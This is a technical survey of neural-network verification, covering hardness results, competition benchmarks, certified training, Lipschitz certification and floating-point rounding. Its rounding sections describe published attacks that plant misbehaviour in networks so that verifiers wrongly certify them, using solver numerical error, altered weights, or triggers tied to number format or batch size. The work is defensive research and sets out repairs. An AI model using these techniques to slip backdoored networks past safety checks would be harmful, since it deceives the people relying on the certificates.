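The ReLUs cause the difficulty. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that without them, the problem reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently. The notes also use the pair from the example, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), in a hardness proof. Since ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) equals *x*, a ReLU layer can pass a number on unchanged, so hardness results for networks with some linear units also apply to networks without linear units.

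Restricting the network's shape does little to make verification easier. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verifying deep networks is easy with one unit per layer but NP-complete with four.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty either:

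- **Smallest harmful change.** *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) considers the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer. Unless every problem in NP is easy, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of roughly ln *n* for a network with *n* neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln *n* is about 9.
- **Largest output, within a factor.** Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that approximating a network's maximum within any factor is NP-hard. Even an algorithm allowed to be wrong by a factor of a million would have to distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, and that can be the whole verification problem.
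- **Worst output, within a fixed amount.** Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that for outputs between 0 and 1, finding the worst one to within any fixed error below 0.25 is NP-hard. They also study networks that run repeatedly on their own output, as a robot's controller might. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer every such question.

A generous tolerance therefore does not guarantee a fast proof, but it helps when a bound that takes little computation is enough to meet the threshold.

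These results describe the hardest networks, and the ones people use can be much easier. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. Froese and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of regions that grows like the width raised to a power, where the exponent is the number of hidden layers times the number of inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, that is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Three tools in the 2026 competition still solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of about two minutes per task.

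### Which networks verifiers can handle now

The competition illustrates the trade-off between computation and precision well because one entrant, SuperSimple, omits branch and bound. It searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation. The table compares SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN, which won again in 2026. A task counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample.

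| Networks | Weights | Numbers in the input | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% | 17.5% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 100% | none |
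| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | none |

Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and SuperSimple 544. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer tasks exclude properties that simple linear bounds can easily prove. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved nearly as many tasks as the winner. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

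The number of weights in a network doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 tasks for VGG16, which has 138 million weights, but failed on more than a third of the tasks for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG16 tasks allow changes to only one pixel, so most ReLUs have inputs whose sign is known. Difficulty depends more on the number of ReLUs whose input sign is uncertain than on the total number of ReLUs.

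How a network represents a function also affects how hard the network is to verify. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites networks without changing their outputs, so that more of their ReLUs have inputs of uncertain sign. A verifier that succeeds on the original network can then fail on the rewritten one.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, are harder to bound because they use attention. For each token (a word or piece of a word), an attention head scores the other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. Each score is a product of quantities that both vary with the input. Ataei proves that this multiplication makes exact certification NP-hard even for two tokens. If the token being compared with the others stays fixed, the exact worst case is easy to compute.

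Ataei also develops a tighter relaxation whose error shrinks with the square of the permitted change. Halving the change cuts this error to a quarter, whereas a cruder method's error may only halve. A tolerance 100 times stricter therefore reduces the permitted change by a factor of about 100 with the cruder method but only about 10 with the tighter one. On the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, the new bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from linear bound propagation. However, each bound covers only one head, so the bounds do not certify the model's answers.

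*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests the next-word predictions of all 124 million weights of GPT-2. Its method estimates how far the outputs can move and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it approved 54% of the test cases at one size of input change, but attacks showed that some approvals were wrong. A factor of 2 eliminated the observed errors but reduced the approval rate to 40%. Choosing a factor because no attack has beaten it is a form of testing, so these approvals aren't sound certificates.

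The competition results of a tool named ACT call for similar caution. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, while the overall winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most tasks with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Its proofs on the transformer tasks may all be correct, but that benchmark can't distinguish a powerful verifier from one that wrongly reports proofs.

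None of these methods comes close to proving anything useful about whole conversations with current chatbots, which are far larger than GPT-2. Bounding the outputs of a small component, or the effect of a small change to the input, is more realistic.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the worst error over a set of inputs around each example, whereas ordinary training reduces the error on the example itself. Developers often compute this bound by interval propagation, so training favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, which leaves the verifier with fewer uncertain ReLUs.

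Training a network to withstand larger changes to its input lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six image classifiers trained with a method that combines interval bounds with attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the standard-width network classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly when trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel, and 57.2% when trained to withstand changes of 8 levels.

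Even with this training, verification took a lot of computation. Before selecting tasks for the competition, the benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, and for one network the share reached 14.33%. Running only the timed-out tasks, one after another, would take about 35 days and produce no answers. The competition used a sample of 60 tasks, in which the designer had deliberately included many hard ones. α,β-CROWN solved 63.3% of the sample, more than any other tool.

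The timeouts are frequent enough to affect a choice between networks. These are the two CIFAR-10 networks for changes of 2 brightness levels:

| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified | Timed out | Certified if every timeout were robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide network's. If every unresolved image turned out to be robust, the wide network would be ahead by two points. An engineer who needs only 60% can accept either network, but one who wants the more robust of the two can't yet tell which it is.

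Training with loose intervals often produces networks with higher certified accuracy than training with tighter relaxations. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to two other properties of a relaxation: whether its bound changes smoothly as the weights change, and how complicated that dependence is. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights, and sudden jumps in the bound can send those adjustments in the wrong direction.

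In one common linear relaxation, a small change in a ReLU's input range can make the lower bound jump. It uses a single lower line for each ReLU, either 0 or *z*, and picks the one that leaves less area between it and the upper line. If the input *z* ranges from *l* = −1 to *u*, the relaxation picks 0 when *u* is 0.99 and *z* when *u* is 1.01, so the lower bound at *z* = −1 drops from 0 to −1. Interval bounds are looser but have no such jump. A developer can therefore train with a loose method and verify with a tight one.

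### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a margin is 0.9 and its Lipschitz constant is at most 30, no input change smaller than 0.9/30 = 0.03 can bring the margin to zero. A global constant holds for all inputs, so an engineer computes it once, and certifying each photograph then takes only one run of the network and a division.

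The usual shortcut is to find a constant for each layer and multiply them. In the example, the first layer turns *x* into *x* and −*x*, neither of which changes more than *x* does, so its constant is 1. ReLU also has a constant of 1. The last layer adds two numbers, and the sum can change by twice as much as either of them, so its constant is 2. The product is therefore 2, although the network's true constant is 1. Since *y* is 0 at *x* = 0, the product proves only that *y* is at most 2, the same failed bound as with intervals.

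The product is calculated as if the change that most affects one layer also produced the change that most affects the next. If this overstates the true effect by a factor of 2 in each of ten layers, the final constant is 1,024 times too large, and the certified change in the photograph example shrinks from 0.03 to about 0.00003. A global constant must also hold for inputs that the network will never receive.

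Tightening a Lipschitz bound can take a lot of computation. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard with two. Lipschitz bounds are most useful when a developer has designed the network to have small constants, or when a system must certify many inputs quickly and has margin to spare.

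### When a loose bound is enough

A sound bound is tight enough once it falls on the right side of the threshold with enough margin for the errors it doesn't cover. If the limit on *y* were 2.5 instead of 1.5, the interval bound of 2 would suffice without further computation. It therefore makes sense to start with the method that needs the least computation and split only the cases it leaves unresolved.

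When a bound fails to prove that a network is safe, the network may be unsafe or the bound may be too loose. Searching for counterexamples can help distinguish these cases. Suppose safety requires a positive margin on every input, and a verifier proves that the minimum margin is at least −0.3. If the worst input an attack finds has a margin of 0.2, the true minimum lies between −0.3 and 0.2, and more computation might tighten the bound enough to prove safety. If the attack finds an input with a margin of −0.1, the network is unsafe and there is no point in tightening the bound.

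Researchers can also overstate what they have proved, for instance by leaving timeouts out of the total. Doing so for the wide CIFAR-10 network would raise its certified accuracy from 60% to 70% with no additional proofs. Reports should count timeouts as uncertified and, when comparing networks, give the number of timeouts for each.

A tight bound may cover a set of inputs too small to matter. In the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, networks recognise objects in a room while the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 tasks, proving the property in 93 of them. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, and a robot's camera shakes far more than that. Anyone relying on such a certificate should compare the permitted set with the changes expected in use before using more computation to tighten the bound.

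## Rounding error in verified networks: failures, repairs and their cost

Rounding in the verifier, as well as in the deployed network, can make a certificate false. Suppose a verifier computes a slack of 0.00001 for a photograph of a stop sign. If the verifier's rounding errors can add up to 0.00002, the true slack may be as low as −0.00001, and the certificate may be false even for the real-arithmetic network.

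These problems need different remedies. Computing with exact fractions removes the verifier's rounding errors, but the network in the car still rounds its results.

### Rounding in the verifier

Many complete verifiers rely on general-purpose mixed-integer programming solvers, which usually work in floating point. Szász and colleagues describe a 2021 attack in which Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in such a solver to hide misbehaviour in the networks they built. The verifier reported these networks as robust.

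Some verifiers use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change, to compute a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input alters the answer. Jin and colleagues (2024), cited in Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), showed that rounding can make the computed radius larger than the true one, and found inputs between the two radii that changed the network's answer.

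Directed rounding and exact fractions both solve this problem, but exact fractions can be slow. A network's Lipschitz constant depends on each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer's weights can lengthen a vector. For the first layer of a CIFAR-10 image classifier, which has 3,072 inputs, Murray reports that computing the norm in exact fractions takes tens of hours. Murray instead runs the time-consuming matrix multiplications in float64, bounds the rounding error of each one and adds that bound to the result. This takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network, and the norms exceed those from exact fractions by at most a few parts in a hundred billion. Power iteration, a popular alternative, approaches the norm from below, so it can produce a Lipschitz constant that is slightly too small, which would make the verifier unsound.

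### Rounding in the deployed network

The deployed network's rounding is harder to deal with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They used 32 certified images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and 32 from CIFAR-10, and treated each image in three steps:

1. Darken the image until MIPVerify can only just certify it.
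2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Make a series of tiny random changes to that altered image, keeping those that lower the deployed network's margin, until the network gives a wrong answer.

Jia and Rinard tried this attack on five implementations of the networks. The implementations had the same weights and number format but used different algorithms for one type of layer. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. It worked in half of the cases for the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, and in about a fifth for the other four. A certificate that holds for one implementation can therefore fail for another.

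CROWN, a looser verifier that uses linear relaxation, did better. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify a network so close to the limit of its robustness. Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN by choosing the network's weights themselves.

Jia and Rinard reject one possible repair, which is to verify a slightly larger set of inputs than the certificate covers. For example, the verifier could allow changes of up to 0.1 per pixel while the certificate claims robustness only up to 0.09999. They object that nobody has proved that such a buffer is large enough, and that a manipulated network can amplify its rounding errors until they exceed it.

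### When the order of operations varies

Many verifiers use directed rounding to compute bounds that are certain to contain the output the network would produce in exact real arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that these bounds may not contain the deployed network's output, because hardware can add the same numbers in different orders.

The toy format from the first section, with three significand bits, illustrates this. In that format, the next number after 8 is 10, and 8 + 1 rounds back to 8. Consider the sum 1 + 1 + 8 − 8. From left to right, the partial results are 2, 10 and 2, all of which the format can represent. A verifier that adds in this order never rounds, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2. If the hardware starts with the 8, each addition of 1 rounds back to 8, and the final result is 0. The verifier's bounds contain the exact sum but not the result the hardware computes.

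Interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier computes them with exactly the same order of operations, number format and rounding rule as the network. If the order varies from run to run, the verifier has to use the order that gives the lowest possible result. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always produce this order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

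They also built networks that behave normally in one computing environment and misbehave in another. One was 98.11% accurate in float64 and 0.11% accurate in float32. Another's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics chip when the batch size, the number of inputs processed together, increased from 1 to 10. The environment triggers the misbehavior, so someone who inspects only the inputs will not find the trigger.

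Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, using 100 images for each manipulated network. No configuration detected the misbehaviour that depended on the number format. Of three networks that reacted to the order of operations, all ten configurations detected the easiest, four detected the one of medium difficulty, and none detected the hardest. The researchers attribute the four detections to luck, because none of the methods guarantees them. The hardest network never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still detect it because the possible orders of operations in a complex system are hard to list.

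The results show that a certificate is incomplete unless it states the environment it covers. Because all of these networks were sabotaged, the results cannot be used to estimate how often networks that have not been sabotaged receive false certificates.

### False certificates from a formally verified program

CROWN's results with the darkened images suggest that a loose method might be safe in practice, because the slack in its bounds could exceed the rounding error. Murray tested this idea on a Lipschitz-based certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier computes with exact fractions and has a computer-checked proof of correctness, so any false certificate must result from rounding in the deployed network.

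The certifier issues a certificate if the margin is greater than *L* × *r* for every competing class. *L* is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, and *r* is the radius, the largest permitted distance between the original and changed inputs. The standard radius for the MNIST network is 0.3, equivalent to changing each of the image's 784 pixels by about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two networks have standard radii of 0.25 (Fashion MNIST, photographs of clothing) and 0.141 (CIFAR-10).

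Murray first looked for false certificates anywhere, including on images altered to lie very close to a boundary between two classes. The search stopped after finding 30 for each of the three networks. In float32 their radii were between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. The radii were larger in float16 (4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³) and smaller in float64 (10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵).

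Next, Murray searched for false certificates on ordinary test images at the standard radii and found none. Such a certificate would be false only if rounding errors exceeded the slack plus the amount by which *L* × *r* overstates the true change in the margin. In normally trained float32 networks, the errors are usually much smaller than that. The search cannot prove that no false certificate exists, but it supports the idea that pessimism protects these networks in practice.

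The protection fails when someone else chooses the weights. Murray added a constant of one million or more to the values in the last hidden layer and cancelled it at the output. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000 + 0.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting the million leaves 0.3125 instead of 0.3. The added constant made the rounding errors in the outputs about a million times larger.

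The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those certificates, all of them ordinary images within the standard radius. Murray also found counterexamples for 204 of the clothing network's certificates and 370 (7.9%) of the CIFAR-10 network's. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

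A team may reasonably expect few false certificates from this source if it trained its own float32 network, but not if it downloaded the weights, because the altered network has the same Lipschitz constants and nearly the same margins as the unaltered one.

### Adding a rounding term to the check

Murray repairs the check by bounding the effect of rounding separately. Let *m* be the exact margin of the real-arithmetic network and *M* the margin of the deployed network. The engineer runs the deployed network on the original input *x*, and so knows *M*(*x*). The certificate must guarantee that *M*(*z*) is positive for every permitted input *z*. The proof has three steps:

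1. At *z*, rounding lowers the margin by at most *B*, so *M*(*z*) ≥ *m*(*z*) − *B*.
2. In exact arithmetic, moving from *x* to *z* lowers the margin by at most *L* × *r*, so *m*(*z*) ≥ *m*(*x*) − *L* × *r*.
3. At *x*, rounding raises the margin by at most *A*, so *m*(*x*) ≥ *M*(*x*) − *A*.

Together these give

*M*(*z*) ≥ *M*(*x*) − *L* × *r* − (*A* + *B*)

and the network is robust at *x* if the right-hand side is positive for every competing class. Rounding appears twice because the argument involves two runs of the deployed network, one on *x* and one on *z*.

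In the road-sign example, the slack before rounding was 0.05. If *A* is 0.01 and *B* is 0.02, the remaining slack is 0.02 and the certificate is sound. If *A* is 0.03 and *B* is 0.04, the remaining slack is −0.02, and the certifier must withhold the certificate that the old check would have issued.

Increasing *L* a little can't replace the rounding term, because *L* × *r* shrinks to zero as two inputs get closer together and rounding errors don't. For example, a network that only adds 1 to its input has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in exact arithmetic. In float32, an input of 2⁻²⁴ gives exactly 1, because the sum lies halfway between two representable numbers and the tie-breaking rule rounds it down. The next larger input gives the next representable number above 1. The inputs differ by 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the outputs by 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 17 million times as much. A Lipschitz constant of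 17 million would cover this jump, but at a radius of 0.3 it would allow the output to change by 5 million, so no input could be certified. A separate rounding term needs to cover only the jump of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

### How the certifier bounds the rounding

To find *A* and *B*, the certifier works through the network one layer at a time. Each unit adds up *n* products of inputs and weights. Rounding changes this sum by at most

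((1 + *u*)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

plus a tiny allowance for results close to zero, where *u* is the unit roundoff. For small *n* × *u*, the first factor is approximately *n* × *u*. The absolute values matter because large products that cancel each other still leave their rounding errors behind, as in the network with the added million.

This bound holds for any order of the additions, so it covers the variation that made the verifiers fail in Szász and colleagues' tests, provided the deployed network uses the stated format.

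Errors from earlier layers also pass through later ones. Suppose the values entering a layer can be wrong by up to 0.001, and the layer can double that error and add up to 0.0005 through its own rounding. The values leaving it can then be wrong by up to 0.0025. After a second such layer, the error can reach 0.0055. Each layer's own rounding error depends on how large its input values can become, so the certifier also tracks an upper limit on the size of those values across all permitted inputs to the network.

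The bound is valid only if nothing overflows. Suppose a unit computes 300 × 300 − 300 × 300 in float16. The exact answer is 0, but each product is 90,000, which is too large for the format and becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number", a special value that no small error bound can describe. Ruling out overflow in the final outputs is not enough, because intermediate results in a sum can also overflow.

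Murray's certifier therefore checks that neither any single product nor the sum of the products' absolute values, with an allowance for rounding, can exceed the format's largest number. Earlier rounding errors can make a layer's inputs larger, so the check uses the previous layer's error limit. The certifier then computes the current layer's error limit for use in checking the next layer.

The repaired check rejected every false certificate that Murray's searches had found. On the networks with the added constant, it issued no certificates at the standard radii. These networks may well be robust on some images, but their rounding errors are too large for the check to prove it.

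A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that hasn't been proved correct. Murray found that TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, replaces extremely small float32 values with zero, which the standard error formula doesn't allow for. The paper provides larger constants that cover this behaviour, but it doesn't cover chips that merge several operations or use their own rounding rules.

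### The price in each number format

Verifiers that account soundly for rounding certify fewer inputs, and how many fewer depends heavily on the number format. The table gives the share of test images that Murray's method certified at the standard radii, along with *n* × *u* for the CIFAR-10 network's first layer, where *n* is 3,072.

| Format | 3,072 × *u* | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 0 | 95.74% | 46.12% |
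| float64 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 95.74% | 46.12% |
| float32 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 95.50% | 18.90% |
| float32, with measurement before deployment | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 95.65% | 32.95% |
| float16 | 1.5 | none | none |

In float64, the rounding term is so small that including it loses no certificates. It is still worth including, because the false certificates with radii around 10⁻¹⁵ show that float64 alone doesn't guarantee soundness.

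The float32 result for CIFAR-10 is much worse than the one for MNIST because CIFAR-10 inputs are large relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the benefit of a certificate depends on the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for another network in the study, which recognises handwritten letters and digits. That network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but lost only 1.16 percentage points, so network size does not explain the poor result. On average, the rounding term for CIFAR-10 was slightly larger than *L* × *r*, so it more than doubled the margin an image needed for a certificate.

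On a physics task with networks of five hidden layers, the cost also rose with width, from 0.42 points at 128 units per layer to 5.93 points at 1,024 units.

Much of this loss comes from allowing for rounding errors that don't occur, and measuring the actual error can recover some of it. Before deployment, an engineer can run the same float32 weights in float64, which represents them exactly. The difference between the two runs at the last hidden layer, plus a tiny bound on the float64 error, bounds the actual rounding error at *x* up to that layer. This gives a smaller *A* and raises the CIFAR-10 rate from 18.90% to 30.14%.

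*B* must cover every permitted input, so the engineer cannot measure it the same way. But the float64 run shows how large the values in each layer are at *x*. Adding the most that a permitted change to the input could contribute to these values gives a limit that holds for all permitted inputs and is often well below the worst-case limit. Smaller values have smaller rounding errors, so *B* shrinks and the rate reaches 32.95%. The certificates remain sound, and checking an image takes about 14 milliseconds on a laptop instead of 6.

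In float16, the product *n* × *u* is 3,072 × 2⁻¹¹ = 1.5. This makes (1 + *u*)ⁿ − 1 about 3.5, so the error bound for the first layer is 3.5 times the sum of the absolute products. The bound is useless because it is larger than the quantities it describes. Murray's program rejects any network with a layer where *n* × *u* reaches 1. The MNIST network has only 784 inputs, which gives 0.38, but its error bound still grows too much over the remaining layers for any image to be certified. The formula would be even less useful for bfloat16, where 3,072 × *u* is 12.

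Float16 networks may still be safe. The bound describes the worst case, and the float16 false certificates that Murray found had radii of at most 0.009, far below the standard radii. Some chips also reduce the error by multiplying in float16 but adding the products in float32. Murray suggests modelling this in future work. Until someone does, a developer who needs a sound certificate from this method should deploy in float32 or float64.

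### A tighter verifier can lose more to rounding

Few other verifiers account for rounding in the deployed network. Murray knows of only one, ERAN, that is public and has worked on networks of this size. Murray compared it with the new certifier on five image classifiers. ERAN uses linear relaxation, which often gives tighter bounds than a global Lipschitz constant.

ERAN's float32 setting verified at most 0.02% of images on four of the five networks. Murray therefore built a more generous version, which does most of its calculations in float64. It undercounts the deployed network's float32 rounding, so its results are higher than a sound version of the same method could achieve. The table shows the share of images that the network classified correctly and each method certified.

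| Network | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, float32 with measurement | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, generous float32 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

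On CIFAR-10, ERAN performs better than Murray's method in exact arithmetic but far worse in float32. ERAN adds a rounding allowance to each product, and these allowances multiply as its analysis works back through the layers, whereas Murray's method adds a single term to the final margin. The best verifier can therefore depend on the number format the network will run in. In float64, both tools keep all their certificates, so ERAN would be the better choice for this network.

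The comparison isn't entirely even. ERAN had the easier task of covering a smaller set of changes inside each radius, but all five networks were trained with methods designed for Lipschitz-based certificates, which favours Murray's certifier. Murray's certifier was also at least 11 times as fast as ERAN, even though it ran on a laptop processor and ERAN ran on a data-centre graphics chip.

### Verifying the program itself

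Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. Existing automated tools for finding bugs in ordinary programs, or proving that there are none, can model floating-point operations bit by bit, so in principle they avoid the gap between the mathematical function and the deployed one.

These tools can't yet handle networks of useful size. Manino and colleagues translated networks and parts of networks into the programming language C and tested eight of the tools on 912 problems with known answers. With 15 minutes per problem, the tools gave the correct answer in 11% of cases on average and a wrong answer in 3%. In most of the remaining cases, they timed out, ran out of memory or failed with an error. The largest networks had 170,000 weights, fewer than the smallest image classifier in Murray's study.

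CBMC gave the most correct answers, solving 371 problems, but it also reported 121 violations that don't exist. Such false alarms waste time, but PeSCo's errors were more dangerous because it declared ten unsafe programs safe. ESBMC, which several of the researchers help to develop, solved 162 problems without a wrong answer. Its 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

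Manino and colleagues took 208 problems for which verifiers had already found counterexamples and ran those counterexamples through the translated C programs. For two of the problems, none of the counterexamples still violated the property. Rounding can therefore remove a violation as well as create one, so a verifier's counterexample needs to be tested on the deployed network before anyone relies on it.

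Software-level verification currently works best on single layers and activation functions. The tools correctly solved 42% of the problems on single layers, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks.

### Choosing a number format that is easier to verify

Developers can also make the proof easier by switching the network to fixed-point arithmetic, which represents each number as an integer with an agreed scale. With eight fractional bits, for example, the computer stores 0.75 as 192, meaning 192/256. Neighbouring values are always 1/256 apart, whereas in floating point the gap grows with the size of the number. Adding fixed-point numbers with the same scale is integer addition, so the order doesn't affect the sum as long as nothing overflows. Rounding occurs mainly after multiplications, and with eight fractional bits it changes a result by at most 1/256.

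*Expanding the Horizons of Finite-Precision Analysis* (Lohar, 2023) presents a method that uses this regularity. The developer states the largest acceptable error in the network's output, and the method chooses how many bits to give each number so that the error provably stays within that limit. The developer can then verify the real-arithmetic network with any sound verifier and subtract the error limit from the slack. The method is designed for small controllers on specialised chips and handles networks with thousands of weights, whereas image classifiers can have millions.

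Quantised networks go further by restricting weights and intermediate values to a small set of levels. Jia and Rinard point out that this can make every implementation compute exactly the same function. Suppose all weights and all inputs to a layer are multiples of 1/16. Every product, and every sum of products, is then a multiple of 1/256 (about 0.0039). If a chip's rounding error never exceeds 0.001, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer. Within that bound, the size of the chip's errors and the order of its additions don't affect the rounded result, so the verifier can analyse the same function that the chip computes.

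Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) note in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that contains all of NP. A fixed-point network with a proven error limit avoids this difficulty, because the verifier only has to analyse the real-arithmetic network. However, the guarantee must then include a margin for rounding error, which isn't needed when a quantised network is verified directly.

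### Rounding as a disturbance in a control system

A network that steers a vehicle has to keep it safe over a long sequence of decisions, and a rounding error in one decision changes the situation in which the network makes the next. Teuber and colleagues treat rounding as a disturbance, as engineers treat a noisy sensor or an imprecise motor. They assume that an adversary may change each of the network's outputs by up to a fixed amount δ, and prove that the system still stays safe indefinitely.

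Their introductory example is a robot that moves along a corridor towards a wall. At regular intervals it chooses a speed low enough that it can't reach the wall before its next decision. This strategy is safe in exact arithmetic, but if the robot can only stop or move forward, any disturbance makes it unsafe. Once the robot is almost touching the wall, the only safe speed is zero, and even a speed of 0.000001 eventually causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can still push the robot forward bit by bit, so the robot needs to be able to reverse.

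The same weakness appeared in a more realistic system, an adaptive cruise control that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. An earlier proof relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate when necessary. Any disturbance could make a real car brake slightly less, so the proof did not apply to it. Calculating with more digits would not have helped, because the proof allowed for no error. Teuber and colleagues changed the control strategy and proved the new one safe for acceleration errors of up to 1.0. Verifying the network with the disturbance took 9.3 minutes instead of 2.

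Some controllers choose among a few actions, such as braking, coasting and accelerating. Near the boundary between two actions, even the smallest error can change the choice, so no number format can guarantee that the deployed network always chooses the same action as the real-arithmetic one. The proof must instead show that both actions are safe wherever an error could change the choice. Teuber and colleagues proved this for a cruise control with three actions and errors of up to 0.01 in the network's outputs.

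Once the tolerance is known, software can search for the fixed-point program that stays within it and uses the fewest resources. The robot's controller is a simple formula, and with 32-bit numbers its worst-case error was about 0.000005, although the proof holds for errors up to 0.25. A program that used the full tolerance needed at most 17 bits per number and ran in 30 processor cycles instead of 68.

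The savings were much smaller for real networks. The cruise-control network has over 12,000 weights, and even with a tolerance of 1.0, the software needed 31- and 32-bit numbers to guarantee the error limit. The program took about an hour and a half to generate and ran no faster than the version that used 32 bits throughout. Two networks for aircraft collision avoidance needed 42 bits when every number had the same length. The proof has to cover the worst combination of errors across thousands of operations, so even a generous tolerance may not allow a short number format.

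## Judging borderline answers from a verifier

Suppose two verifiers check the same road-sign classifier. One proves that the margin is positive for every permitted image. The other returns an image for which it computes a margin of −0.000001. One of the tools may have a bug, but both could also be right if the proof is about the real-arithmetic network and the counterexample is about the deployed one.

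The tools may also be checking different conditions. A program that checks constraints can let each one be violated by up to a small fixed amount, to allow for rounding. Verification researchers call this amount a tolerance, but "allowance" is clearer here because the amount doesn't have to be derived from a decision.

### How an allowance changes the problem

No real number satisfies the inequality *x*² ≤ −0.0000005, because a square is never negative. With an allowance of 0.000001, the inequality becomes *x*² ≤ 0.0000005, and *x* = 0 satisfies it. Verifiers search for counterexamples by solving sets of constraints like this one, so an allowance can make a verifier report a counterexample to a property that is true.

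An allowance on the inputs can change the margin more, because the network may amplify it. Suppose the permitted inputs run from 0 to 0.1 and the margin is 1,000 × (0.1 − *x*) + 0.0005. The lowest permitted margin is 0.0005, at *x* = 0.1. An input of 0.100001 is only a millionth outside the permitted set, but its margin is −0.0005.

### Delta-complete procedures

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, make the allowance part of the answer. The user chooses a positive number δ, and the procedure returns one of two answers:

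- **"unsat"**: no input satisfies the constraints as written.
- **"δ-sat"**: some input satisfies the constraints after each has been loosened by δ.

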